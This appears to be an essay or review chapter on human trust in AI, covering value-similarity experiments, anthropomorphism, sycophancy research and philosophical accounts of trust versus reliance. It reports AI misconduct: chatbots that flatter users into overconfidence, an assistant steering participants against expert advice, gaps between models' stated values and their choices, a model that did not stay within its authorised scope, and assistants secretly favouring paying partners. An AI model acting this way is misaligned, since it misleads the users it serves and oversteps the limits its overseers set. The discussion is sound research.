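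People do not seem to separate questions of fact from questions of value when choosing between agents. In Li and Xu's second experiment, participants preferred the agent with similar values about as strongly on both. Someone's views on tradition may help predict whether she will give advice one likes on a family dispute, but they are very weak evidence of whether she has the facts about a medicine right.

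Whether people rely more on an AI that shares their values depends on how reliance is measured. *How does value similarity affect human reliance* (2023) reports an experiment in which an AI with similar or different ethical values advised people on allocating kidneys. When the AI disagreed with them, participants changed their minds more often if its values were similar. Over all decisions, however, the AI with different values had more influence. This can happen because an AI with different values disagrees more often. If one AI disagrees with a user in 10 cases out of 100 and persuades her in 4, while another disagrees in 40 and persuades her in 12, the second persuades her in a smaller share of disagreements (30% rather than 40%) but changes three times as many decisions.

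The effect in that experiment came from the values the AI displayed in its recommendations and did not depend on whether participants perceived the AI as similar to themselves. This fits poorly with the theory that perceived similarity produces trust. People may simply find it easier to accept a recommendation from a source that has mostly agreed with them.

Di Scala, de Boer and Yolum (2026), in *I Don't Know*, write that experiments "hint" at appropriate trust when an AI shows values similar to the user's. The studies of value similarity described here are weak support for that, because most measured how much people trusted an agent without varying how good it was, so they could not have detected misplaced trust. Yang, Kagawa and Baba (2026), in *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?*, warn that explanations matched to a user's criteria can steer her decisions, especially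 when the explanations are inaccurate but plausible. For example, a physician who worries mainly about missed cases might accept a wrong recommendation because its explanation mentions them.

A better test would vary an agent's values and accuracy separately, and check whether people notice a drop in accuracy as quickly when the agent shares their values. Meanwhile, designers can help people judge the two separately. Li and Xu recommend that medical systems display the ethical principles and trade-offs behind their advice. The surgery aid, for example, would show "15 per cent" next to "one missed case counts as nine unnecessary operations". The physician could then check the percentage against her patients' results and replace the trade-off with her own.

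## What changes when a machine speaks as if it had values?

When a surgical decision aid displays "one missed case counts as nine unnecessary operations", the physician can check and replace that number. A chatbot might instead write that it would hate to see a patient go untreated. Because a caring colleague could say the same, the physician may wonder what the chatbot wants, and perhaps trust it for wanting the right thing. But she can infer little from the sentence about what the chatbot will advise for the next patient. Most experiments examine only what users believe about a talking machine, which is a separate question from what the machine does.

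### Why people attribute intentions to a machine that talks

People responded socially to computers long before chatbots could hold a conversation. *The User-In-Context Framework* (Fabes, Martin and Costanzo, 2026) reviews experiments from the 1990s in which people were polite to polite computers, applied gender stereotypes to them and favoured a computer on their own team. The participants did this even while denying that computers deserved such treatment, which suggests that they reacted automatically. A manager who thanks a chatbot may therefore not believe that it has feelings, and her thanks are weak evidence that she trusts it.

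Fabes and colleagues also describe a theory by the psychologists Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo of when people attribute human qualities to things. People do this more when their knowledge of humans comes to mind and seems to apply, when they want to understand or predict the thing, and when they lack human company. Conversation probably strengthens the first condition, because words like "I" and "sorry" fit what people know about other people. A chatbot's changeable answers may also make people more eager to understand or predict it. "It wants to please me" is an easy explanation for a flattering answer, and that explanation may predict the next answer quite well whether or not the system wants anything.

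*The Mind in the Machine* argues that people trust technology more when they attribute human mental qualities to it, and that a human-like appearance matters only if it leads them to do so. Many experiments changed a robot's appearance without checking whether people then thought it had a mind.

A machine that speaks can meet the 1995 model's condition about volition more easily than a pump can, and it may start to seem sensible to ask whether the machine is honest. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a review, describes a study in which people who saw their voice assistant as more human-like also trusted its integrity more. It is unclear which caused which, since trusting an assistant may lead people to see it as human-like. *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?* cites evidence that customers saw a human-like chatbot as more honest and were then more willing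 to forgive its failures. Neither finding shows that the more human-like systems behaved more honestly.

### Human likeness and failing advice

de Visser, Monfort and colleagues (2016), in *Almost Human*, tested whether a human-like adviser keeps people's trust for longer when its advice gets worse. In three experiments, participants received advice from a computer, an avatar or a human, and the advice gradually became less reliable. Trust in the more human-like agents held up better, especially when participants were more uncertain. The researchers call this trust resilience. When the agents also tried to repair trust as a person would, the differences between them largely disappeared.

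The advice was deteriorating, so people whose trust in the avatar was resilient were becoming less well calibrated than people who gave up on the computer. The result about trust repair also matters for chatbots, which can all apologise fluently, because it suggests that a machine with no face or body may keep people's trust through words alone.

A later experiment did not confirm the effect. *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents* (Hapsari, Stemler and Pieschl, 2024) reports a study in which 60 participants guessed the meanings of 96 foreign words with help from a human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer. The share of correct recommendations fell from 100 per cent to 67.5, then 50, then zero. Trust declined differently across the agents, but there was little evidence that it was resilient for any of them. Each participant worked with all four, so participants may have noticed that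 the agents were all failing in the same way. The experiment could also have missed a small effect with a sample of 60.

Meta-analyses find that human likeness raises trust on average. *Talking body* cites one of 78 robot studies, with about 6,000 participants, that found a medium-sized positive effect. It cites another on robots, chatbots and other AI in customer service, with 108 samples and about 11,000 participants, that also found a positive effect.

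Much of this evidence is about the trust people report. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (Alipour, Hartmann and Alimardani, 2025) reviewed 53 studies of agents that look almost human and found that most used still images or imaginary situations and asked people to rate their own trust. The review also describes an experiment by Kulms and Kopp in which participants reported more trust in an agent that seemed more human, but whether they acted on its advice depended on how good the advice was.

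The model in *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* predicts that people will rate an assistant as more trustworthy if its picture shows a realistic humanoid robot instead of a camera eye. It also predicts that they will not get better at deciding when to use the assistant's advice, because the picture contains no information about how reliable the assistant is.

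### Ability, benevolence and integrity in language models

Researchers now apply the three factors of Mayer and colleagues' 1995 model to language models, often with altered definitions. *Mapping Trustworthiness in Large Language Models* (2025) sets out a version that defines benevolence as the AI's intent to act in users' best interests and integrity as "adherence to ethical standards". This definition of benevolence assumes that the AI has intentions, and the definition of integrity doesn't specify whose standards count, whereas in the 1995 model the trustor decides. This version also adds predictability as a fourth factor, which Mayer and colleagues deliberately kept separate from trust.

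Perceived competence seems to be the best predictor of trust in these systems. Bouyzourn and Birch (2025), in *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, surveyed 115 students at the University of Edinburgh, two thirds of them in computer science. Expertise and ethical risk predicted overall trust best among seven perceived qualities. Transparency and ease of use were weaker predictors, and human likeness and reputation did not predict trust significantly. Frequent users trusted ChatGPT more than infrequent ones (3.4 against 2.9 out of 5), while students who said they understood how language models work trusted it less than the others (3.1 against 3.4).

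The survey also shows how far perceived ability can differ from real ability. Students gave ChatGPT some of their lowest ratings for citing references, which it was known to invent. Yet their overall trust was more closely related to confidence in its references than to confidence in its work on any other task. Bouyzourn and Birch take this as a sign that some students relied on it too much. But students who already trusted ChatGPT in general may have given it high marks for everything.

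Predicting whether people will rely on a machine requires observing their decisions as well as giving them questionnaires. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) told 407 people about an imaginary city that planned automatic flood barriers. Experts in the scenario recommended setting money aside for the project's risks. Participants approved or rejected this budget, talked to an assistant built on the language model GPT-5.4, and then decided again. The assistant always argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. Some versions were warm, with praise and emojis, and some explained their points with analogies from the participant's work or hobbies.

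Of the participants who had first approved the budget, between 54 and 60 per cent rejected it after the conversation, depending on the version. Only 9.5 per cent of those who had first rejected it later approved it. The experiment had no group that reconsidered without an assistant, so we can't tell how many people would have switched anyway.

Participants noticed the assistant's warmth, but it did not significantly change their trust. Trust in the assistant's competence predicted whether they finally rejected the budget (standardised coefficient .21), while emotional trust did not. The two kinds of trust had a correlation of about .77, which makes their separate effects hard to estimate. Yazan and colleagues measured trust after the second decision, so some participants may have rated the assistant as competent because they had just followed it.

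Ability therefore seems to be the best predictor of both trust and reliance, as in the meta-analysis of trust between people. But neither study measured ability, benevolence and integrity together, and the Edinburgh students' concern with ethical risk suggests that users of language models consider more than ability.

### Principles that anyone can read

To judge integrity as the 1995 model defines it, the manager needs to know a trustee's principles and whether the trustee keeps to them. She usually has to infer a colleague's principles from what he does. She can read the principles of some chatbots, because their developers publish documents that describe how the models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models.

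The manager can read these documents to judge whether she finds their rules acceptable. The Model Spec ranks OpenAI's rules above the instructions of a company that builds a product on the model, and generally ranks that company's instructions above the user's. If a supplier built her shortlisting assistant on such a model, the supplier's instructions can override hers. She may consider that reasonable for a shop's help desk but not for a tool that screens her applicants. In its constitution, which it rewrote in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to put safety, meaning not undermining human oversight of AI, ahead of its other values when they conflict. A reader could find that principle wise or excessive.

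Reading a model's published principles cannot show whether the model adheres to them. In van de Poel's terms, a published principle is an intended value, which training may fail to embody in the model. Anthropic acknowledges in its constitution that its training methods are imperfect.

In *SpecEval* (2025), Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues tested whether models follow their developers' published guidelines. They took more than 100 statements from the guidelines, generated questions to test each one, and had language models judge whether the answers complied. Across 16 models from six developers, they found gaps in compliance of up to 20 per cent. The judges included the developers' own models. A model has a clear problem if it fails when its own developer's model is the judge, but a pass is less informative because both models may have the same flaws.

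Shen, Clark and Mitra compared what models say they value with what they choose in *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025). They asked each model how much it agreed with a value, then had it choose between an action that expressed the value and one that went against it. The test covered 14,800 actions on eleven social topics in twelve cultures. The choices often failed to match the stated values, and the gap varied considerably between models and situations. People also fail to act on values they profess, but a manager usually has other evidence about a colleague who says he values fairness, while a new user may have only the chatbot's description of itself. The models also made their choices by answering questions, and they may choose differently when they can send an email or delete a file.

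A capable model will not necessarily keep to the limits set for it, either. Reuters reported in September 2026, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

Flattery is a more ordinary test, because both documents tell models to avoid it. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave eleven models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The top-voted reply to every post said that the poster had behaved badly. On average, the models disagreed in 51 per cent of cases. One forum's verdicts can be wrong, and an average over models from seven developers can't show whether any one company's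 model followed its own document, but the result does show the need to check whether models follow such principles.

Newer models also differ in how much they flatter. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, Yu and Rau (2026) had ten models respond to 20 real conflicts at work or in private life and then rate one another's answers for flattery. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest average, while GLM-5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Doubao Seed 1.8 had the highest, all above 4.3 on a seven-point scale. Yu and Rau found that models' ratings differ somewhat from people's, so the order is more informative than the exact scores.

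### Agreement without principles

A chatbot that flatters its users seems to share their values, whatever they are. A manager who values frankness may find that it seems to value frankness too, while her deputy, who values tact, finds that it seems to value tact. Both then perceive the kind of similarity that raised trust in the value-similarity experiments, although the chatbot adheres to neither principle and so has no more integrity than before.

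Suppose the manager has criticised her deputy in front of the team and thinks there is a 60 per cent chance she was right to. A candid adviser would support her 90 per cent of the time if she was right and 20 per cent if she was wrong. A flatterer would support her 95 per cent of the time if she was right and 90 per cent if she was wrong. By Bayes' rule, the candid adviser's support should raise her estimate from 60 to 87 per cent, while the flatterer's should raise it only to 61. If she mistakes the flatterer for a candid adviser, that support will make her far too confident that she was right.

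Cheng and colleagues tested how people react to such support in two experiments. In the first, 804 participants imagined themselves in a dispute where Reddit users had judged the writer to be in the wrong, then read an AI's answer that either sided with the writer or agreed with the Reddit verdict. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the user's actions as either justified or unjustified. Participants rated their trust with the second version of the MDMT, in which moral trust includes items such as being truthful and having integrity.

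| Average with the flattering AI, compared with the critical one | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in its performance | 6% higher | 8% higher |
| Moral trust | 6% higher | 9% higher |
| Perceived quality of its answers | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Willingness to use it again | 13% higher | 13% higher |
| Belief that they were in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 28% lower | 10% lower |

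Participants thus attributed more integrity to the flattering AI than to the critical one. They called the two "objective" or "fair" about equally often, so many seem to have taken the flattering AI's support for an independent judgement. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), the version of the research published in *Science*, reports three experiments with 2,405 participants and again finds that people became less willing to take responsibility and repair the relationship.

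The comparison makes it hard to say how much trust flattery adds. In the live conversations, the supportive chatbot was compared with one instructed to treat the user's actions as "morally unacceptable", so some of the difference in trust may come from distrust of a harsh critic. Nobody had independently judged these real conflicts either, so the supportive chatbot may have been right to side with some participants.

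*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compares an ordinary AI with an objective version and two flattering ones. Participants trusted the ordinary AI most, with an average of 4.26 out of 5, compared with 3.73 for the objective version. Objectivity seems to have lowered trust, rather than extra flattery raising it, although the ordinary AI may already have been somewhat agreeable. The objective version was also much more likely to reduce people's confidence in their opinions, which might be what a good adviser should do.

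Yu and Rau found that trust and perceived competence were highest for neutral or mildly supportive responses to conflicts, and dropped once the support became flattery. They used a language model to help write five kinds of response: critical, neutral, mildly supportive, flattering and extremely flattering. About 500 people rated responses to private conflicts and another 500 rated responses to conflicts at work. The drop was clearest for conflicts at work.

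These results are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues, whose participants saw only support or criticism and so could not show a preference for something in between. Yu and Rau may also have influenced their results by asking participants, for each response, whether the AI was siding with them just to please them. Someone who has just considered that question is more likely to distrust a flatterer than someone who is talking about her own quarrel and enjoying the support.

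*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it helps to make people suspect a chatbot of flattery. The 2,610 participants each discussed a conflict of their own with the same flattering chatbot. Some saw no label, and some saw only that the chatbot was an AI. Others saw a banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and some of these banners added that such agreement can harm relationships and well-being.

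Simply labelling the chatbot as an AI had no detectable effect. The two warnings about flattery reduced moral trust by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations and trust in performance by 0.11. The warnings did not significantly change how right participants thought they were or their willingness to repair the relationship. Participants also felt just as understood and cared for as before, which Ibrahim and colleagues suggest may be how flattery keeps its influence.

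The contrast between trust and influence is less sharp than it first seems. The warnings lowered participants' belief that they were right by 0.08 or 0.09 standard deviations, not much less than the drop in performance trust. Ibrahim and colleagues had decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 would be large enough to matter, and the confidence intervals for the drop in this belief extend to about 0.2, so a useful effect remains possible. But if a warning makes users trust a chatbot less, they may not follow its advice less.

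The manager can test a chatbot's support without knowing its motives. She can open a new conversation, with stored memory turned off, and describe the dispute as her deputy would, without changing the facts. If the chatbot now sides with the deputy, its support isn't evidence of who was right. She should repeat the test a few times, since a single change of verdict could be chance.

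## Is it a mistake to trust a machine that has no values of its own?

If the chatbot gives the same verdict whichever side of the dispute the manager describes, she has learned something useful about how it behaves. She may still wonder whether she should trust it or just use it. The experiments show that people do trust machines, at least as questionnaires measure trust, but they don't show whether people have good reason to. Philosophers have mostly approached that question by asking how trusting someone differs from relying on them.

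### Betrayed or merely disappointed

Immanuel Kant kept such regular habits that his neighbours could use him as a clock. Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), points out that if he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. They relied on his habits, whereas to trust someone, for Baier, is to rely on their good will. As a first approximation, she defines trust as accepting vulnerability to ill will, or a lack of good will, that is possible but not expected. People can still rely on others after they have stopped trusting them. Shoppers who learn that someone has poisoned food in their local shop may keep buying there because they count on new security guards to frighten poisoners off.

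*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) retells an example closer to the manager's situation. A sexist employer treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. If they know this, they can rely on him while the sanctions last, but they do not trust him, so he can disappoint them without betraying them.

Predicting that someone will do something is likewise different from holding them to it. The manager predicts that her colleague's list will arrive on Friday, because it always does, and if it comes on Monday, she revises her prediction. She also holds him to including qualified women, because he ought to. If he leaves them out, she has no reason to revise her view of what he should have done, and she can ask him to explain himself.

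Later philosophers mostly kept Baier's contrast but doubted that trust depends on good will. In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, C. Thi Nguyen cites Onora O'Neill's observation that a patient may trust a doctor simply because the doctor is professional. For Katherine Hawley, trusting people means believing they have made a commitment and relying on them to keep it. Her account fits the honest colleague, whose list the manager would accept even though the colleague has no special regard for the manager.

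### The argument that people can only rely on AI

Ryan was responding to the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, which in 2019 wanted AI systems themselves to be trustworthy, as well as the people and organisations behind them. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who belonged to the group, called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", as *Keep Trusting* reports. Ryan's argument can be set out in steps:

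1. To trust someone, and not merely rely on them, is to expect them to act from good will or from a commitment they ought to honour.
2. Only something that can feel can act from good will.
3. Only something that can answer for its conduct can have such a commitment.
4. AI systems cannot feel and cannot answer for their conduct.
5. So people can rely on AI systems, but any trust they place in them is misplaced.

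The conclusion follows if the premises are true. Ryan grants that people can have confidence in an AI system, think it competent and be vulnerable to it. Some theorists would call that trust, but he calls it reliance because it leaves out the trustee's motives. *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* reaches the same conclusion about AI in medicine.

Ryan supports the first premise with two points from O'Neill. Competent people who share the same evidence should agree on how reliable someone is, but they need not agree on whether to trust him. People also sometimes trust those with a poor record, as when former enemies sign a peace treaty. Both points suggest that trust involves more than a track record, but the extra element need not be a belief about motives. In the 1995 model, it could be the trustor's own propensity to trust, and the trustee need only appear to act with volition. Ryan would reply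 that trust based on a false appearance exists but is misplaced, which is how he answers Mark Coeckelbergh's argument that people can have a "quasi trust" in machines that seem like social beings. The model and Ryan's argument are compatible because the model describes an attitude and Ryan asks when that attitude is appropriate.

The second premise is hard to reconcile with Ryan's acceptance that organisations can be trusted. A firm has no feelings beyond those of its staff. Karen Jones, whose account of good will Ryan uses, holds that a trustee must have a will, but she interprets this broadly enough to include firms and government bodies. In a passage quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, she writes that only agents, "natural or artificial", can be trusted. She may have been thinking of firms when she wrote "artificial", but even a firm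 is a counterexample to the premise if it can have good will without feelings of its own. Ryan could save the premise by treating trust in a firm as trust in the people who work there.

The third premise is more plausible, because it makes little sense to hold something to a commitment that it cannot understand. However, Ryan opposes treating AI as answerable partly because doing so would let developers escape responsibility. That is a good reason not to let a company blame its software, but it does not show what software is capable of. Blame can also be shared, since a firm remains responsible for its hiring even when an employee is at fault.

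Ryan limits the fourth premise to narrow AI, meaning systems built for specific tasks, because in 2020 he considered anything more general speculative. A program that only scores applications fits this definition, but a chatbot that comments on a quarrel and then writes a job advertisement is not clearly narrow. Ryan also argues that an AI's emotional reactions are defined in advance by somebody, which describes language models poorly because nobody writes their answers beforehand. The premise therefore needs a separate defence for chatbots, although these objections don't show that chatbots can feel or be held responsible for what they do.

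Wacquez, Zibetti and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?*, also conclude that a robot can disappoint but not betray, because betrayal requires self-interest and an intention to harm. They attribute this distinction to Baier, but her account of betrayal requires only a lack of good will. A colleague who leaves out women because he can't be bothered to read their applications gains little and means no harm, yet he still lets the manager down.

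### Trusting the people behind the machine

One reply is that in trusting the program, the manager is ultimately trusting its makers. Sanford Goldberg argues along these lines that someone who feels betrayed by a broken phone is really blaming the manufacturer. Lee and See similarly argued that automation embodies its designers' intentions. Ryan can accept this reply too. In his example, people who bid on eBay rely on its software but trust the company to deal with fraud.

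Nguyen objects that trust in a thing often depends on something its makers cannot tell us. A climber deciding whether to use an old rope needs to know what has happened to it, and the manufacturer's good intentions will not help. Developers also often do not understand how machine-learning systems work internally. Both points apply to a shortlisting program trained on the firm's own hiring records, which may have picked up a bias that its vendor does not know about. The manager's trust in the vendor gives her a reason to believe its description of how it built and tested the program, but she needs other evidence before she accepts the lists.

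### Trusting a rope

Nguyen argues that people can also trust objects directly. To trust something in this sense is to rely on it with a settled disposition not to question whether it will do its job. An experienced climber doesn't think about the rope. A beginner may know that such ropes hardly ever break but still worry all the way up, and so relies on the rope without yet trusting it.

According to Nguyen, people say that the ground betrayed them in an earthquake, or that their memory has, because they had made these things part of how they act and think. A collapsing bookshelf is merely annoying, but when a car's steering fails, it feels like more than a disappointment because the driver had been using the car almost as an extension of herself. Nguyen does not claim that objects deserve moral criticism, so his account rejects only the first premise of Ryan's argument, by describing a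 kind of trust that involves no belief about motives. Coliva (2025), in *Hinge trust*, also allows trust in objects and artifacts, as a stance people take before they can form justified beliefs.

An unquestioning attitude can be appropriate to a machine and still be unwise. *Caveat usor* ("let the user beware", 2023) accepts that people can trust AI in Nguyen's sense but does not recommend doing so without qualification. Beginner climbers learn to trust the rope by deliberately falling onto it until they are bored, and every fall tests whether it holds. A manager who has accepted fifty shortlists may be just as relaxed, but she never saw whom they left out, so she may have tested very little.

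The manager can't question everything, though, because rereading all 200 applications would mean the program saves her no time. On Nguyen's account, someone can doubt a thing in general and still accept what it delivers in each case. His example is a researcher who studies how often people misremember but doesn't question her own memory of breakfast. The manager could likewise accept each week's list and have someone check a random sample of the rejected applications every three months.

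### Competence and alignment

In *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (2024), Manzini, Keeling and colleagues at Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind set out what would justify trust in assistants that plan and act on a user's behalf. They accept that it may be a category error to base such trust on an assistant's motives or commitments. But they argue that the word "trust" still applies, because the assistants are opaque, complex and increasingly autonomous, which leaves users uncertain about what the assistants will do.

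Uncertainty alone can't be enough for trust, or the farmer in Mayer and colleagues' example would trust the weather. Manzini and colleagues also say that trust is justified if the assistant is competent and aligned with the user's values and interests, which in turn requires a developer with the competence, motives and commitments to build such an assistant. They present alignment as a combination of integrity and benevolence from the 1995 model. These conditions raise four questions about the shortlisting program.

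| | Competence | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Program | Can it tell suitable applicants from unsuitable ones? | Does it rank them by criteria the manager accepts? |
| Vendor | Can it build and test such a program properly? | Does it want her to hire well, or does it profit from something else? |

The conditions can fail separately. Manzini and colleagues imagine a user who thinks of her assistant as a friend who books holidays to suit her, but its developer has designed it to favour airlines and hotels that pay. A program that is otherwise excellent at judging CVs could similarly favour applicants from a recruitment agency that pays the program's vendor. Misalignment can also be accidental, as when a developer trains a medical assistant on a forum where people without expertise discuss their illnesses.

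Ryan could accept all four conditions and call the result justified reliance, so to that extent the disagreement is about the word "trust". The conditions on the developer are useful under either name, because people can't tell from a good record why it is good. The women who work for the sexist employer need to know about the sanctions to predict what he would do without them. Similarly, the manager needs to know whether her vendor would still test for bias if customers stopped asking about it.

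To help users judge, Manzini and colleagues call for evidence about the assistant's design, the developer's practices and third-party oversight. They acknowledge that such evidence reduces the need for trust.

### Can training give a system values?

A model successfully trained to follow its developers' published principles would apply them even to cases that nobody had foreseen. Integrity also seems to require having values. Whether the model would have values depends on what it takes to have a value, which philosophers dispute even for people.

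On one view, values are patterns of choice. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that if treating something as having beliefs and desires predicts its behaviour reliably and in detail, then it has them. By that standard, a model values fairness if it chooses fairly across many situations, including unfamiliar ones and ones where an unfair answer would please the user. Researchers can test for this. Shen, Clark and Mitra found a mismatch between models' stated values and their choices, which would count as evidence against the models having those values. The sexist employer seems to be a counterexample, because he chooses fairly without valuing fairness. A defender of the view can reply that he would stop choosing fairly if the sanctions disappeared. Researchers would therefore need to observe a model when it has no sign that anyone is checking.

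Ryan's argument suggests a stricter view, that a value must matter to whoever holds it. He writes that decisions made by AI "do not matter to it". One might object that a cold person who always keeps her word has integrity, which Mayer and colleagues separate from benevolence, but even she may be ashamed to break a promise. People dispute whether any AI system has a comparable state, and what a chatbot writes about itself is weak evidence, since it has learned from human writing how people describe caring.

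Holding a principle may also mean being answerable for it. A colleague who believes in fair selection can defend the principle, admit that he broke it and accept the consequences. A chatbot can produce the defence and the admission, but it normally bears no consequences and may retain nothing of the conversation. Some people would add that its conduct merely reflects its programming. Herman Tavani gives this reason in a story that Ryan discusses, about a robot driver that refuses to run a red light on the way to a hospital. Tavani feels let down but thinks it unfair to say that the robot betrayed him, since it could not have done otherwise. That reason may apply equally to the colleague, who did not choose the upbringing that made him fair. A better reason is that he can reconsider what he was taught, whereas a chatbot's weights normally stay fixed until its developer changes them. But this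 difference depends on how companies currently run their models, and it would shrink if a system could make lasting changes to its own principles.

On Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp's account, as Mitja Kara summarises it, an AI system is trustworthy if it reliably fulfils its intended function within ethically acceptable boundaries. The system needs no values of its own, but somebody has to decide where the boundaries lie. A program that marks down applicants over fifty may do what its makers intended, but it is untrustworthy if age discrimination lies outside the boundaries.

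The manager can decide whether to use a program without choosing between these views. All of them allow her to predict its lists from good evidence about its past behaviour. They differ over whether an unfair list justifies resentment as well as a repair, and whether the program could ever be partly to blame.

### What the manager may expect, and who answers for a biased list

The manager can expect fair lists from her colleague before he has a track record. Simion and Willard-Kyle argue that people are entitled to trust someone to do what an operative norm requires unless they have evidence that the person won't. A rule against sex discrimination in hiring is such a norm. If he breaks it, she can demand an explanation and blame him. Wacquez and colleagues note that people who trust someone are also expected not to monitor them constantly, so he could reasonably be offended if she rechecked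 every list.

She owes the program no such restraint, so she can audit every list without wronging anyone and stop using it tomorrow. But she also isn't entitled to expect fairness from it by default, because the norm binds the people who make and use the program, and the program may not understand norms at all. She needs evidence, such as tests on applicants like hers and regular comparisons of its lists with the full applicant pool. If the program fails, she can have it corrected or replace it.

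The vendor can make commitments, so she can hold it to them. She may expect an honest account of what the program is for, how the vendor tested it and where it performs badly. She may also expect notice of updates that change its rankings. If the vendor hid a test that showed bias against women, it betrayed her trust in the full sense. Because the vendor wants to make the sale, she should also ask for some evidence from other sources.

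The women left out by a biased list may never have trusted any of these parties. Alignment with the user does not protect them, since a program could be perfectly aligned with a manager who prefers men. The firm should answer to them because it chose to select applicants this way. Andreas Matthias argues that nobody has enough control over a learning machine to take responsibility for what it does. Ryan replies that companies cannot give up responsibility just because their products behave unexpectedly. Matthias's argument has some force for the first biased list, if the vendor and the firm had both tested the program carefully and found no bias. It has much less force for the tenth, because by then somebody could have compared the lists with the applications, and the firm could have stopped using the program even if nobody could control its scores.

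How much blame each party deserves depends on what went wrong. The vendor is mainly at fault if it knew about the bias and sold the program anyway. Most of the fault is the firm's if it ignored the vendor's warning and trained the program on records from years of hiring men. The colleague shares the blame if he added a filter that rejects anyone with a career break, and so does the manager if she had the statistics and never looked at them. If the vendor built its product on another company's model, it may have a complaint against that company. Legal liability varies between countries, but the firm can reconsider the rejected applications before anyone settles these questions.
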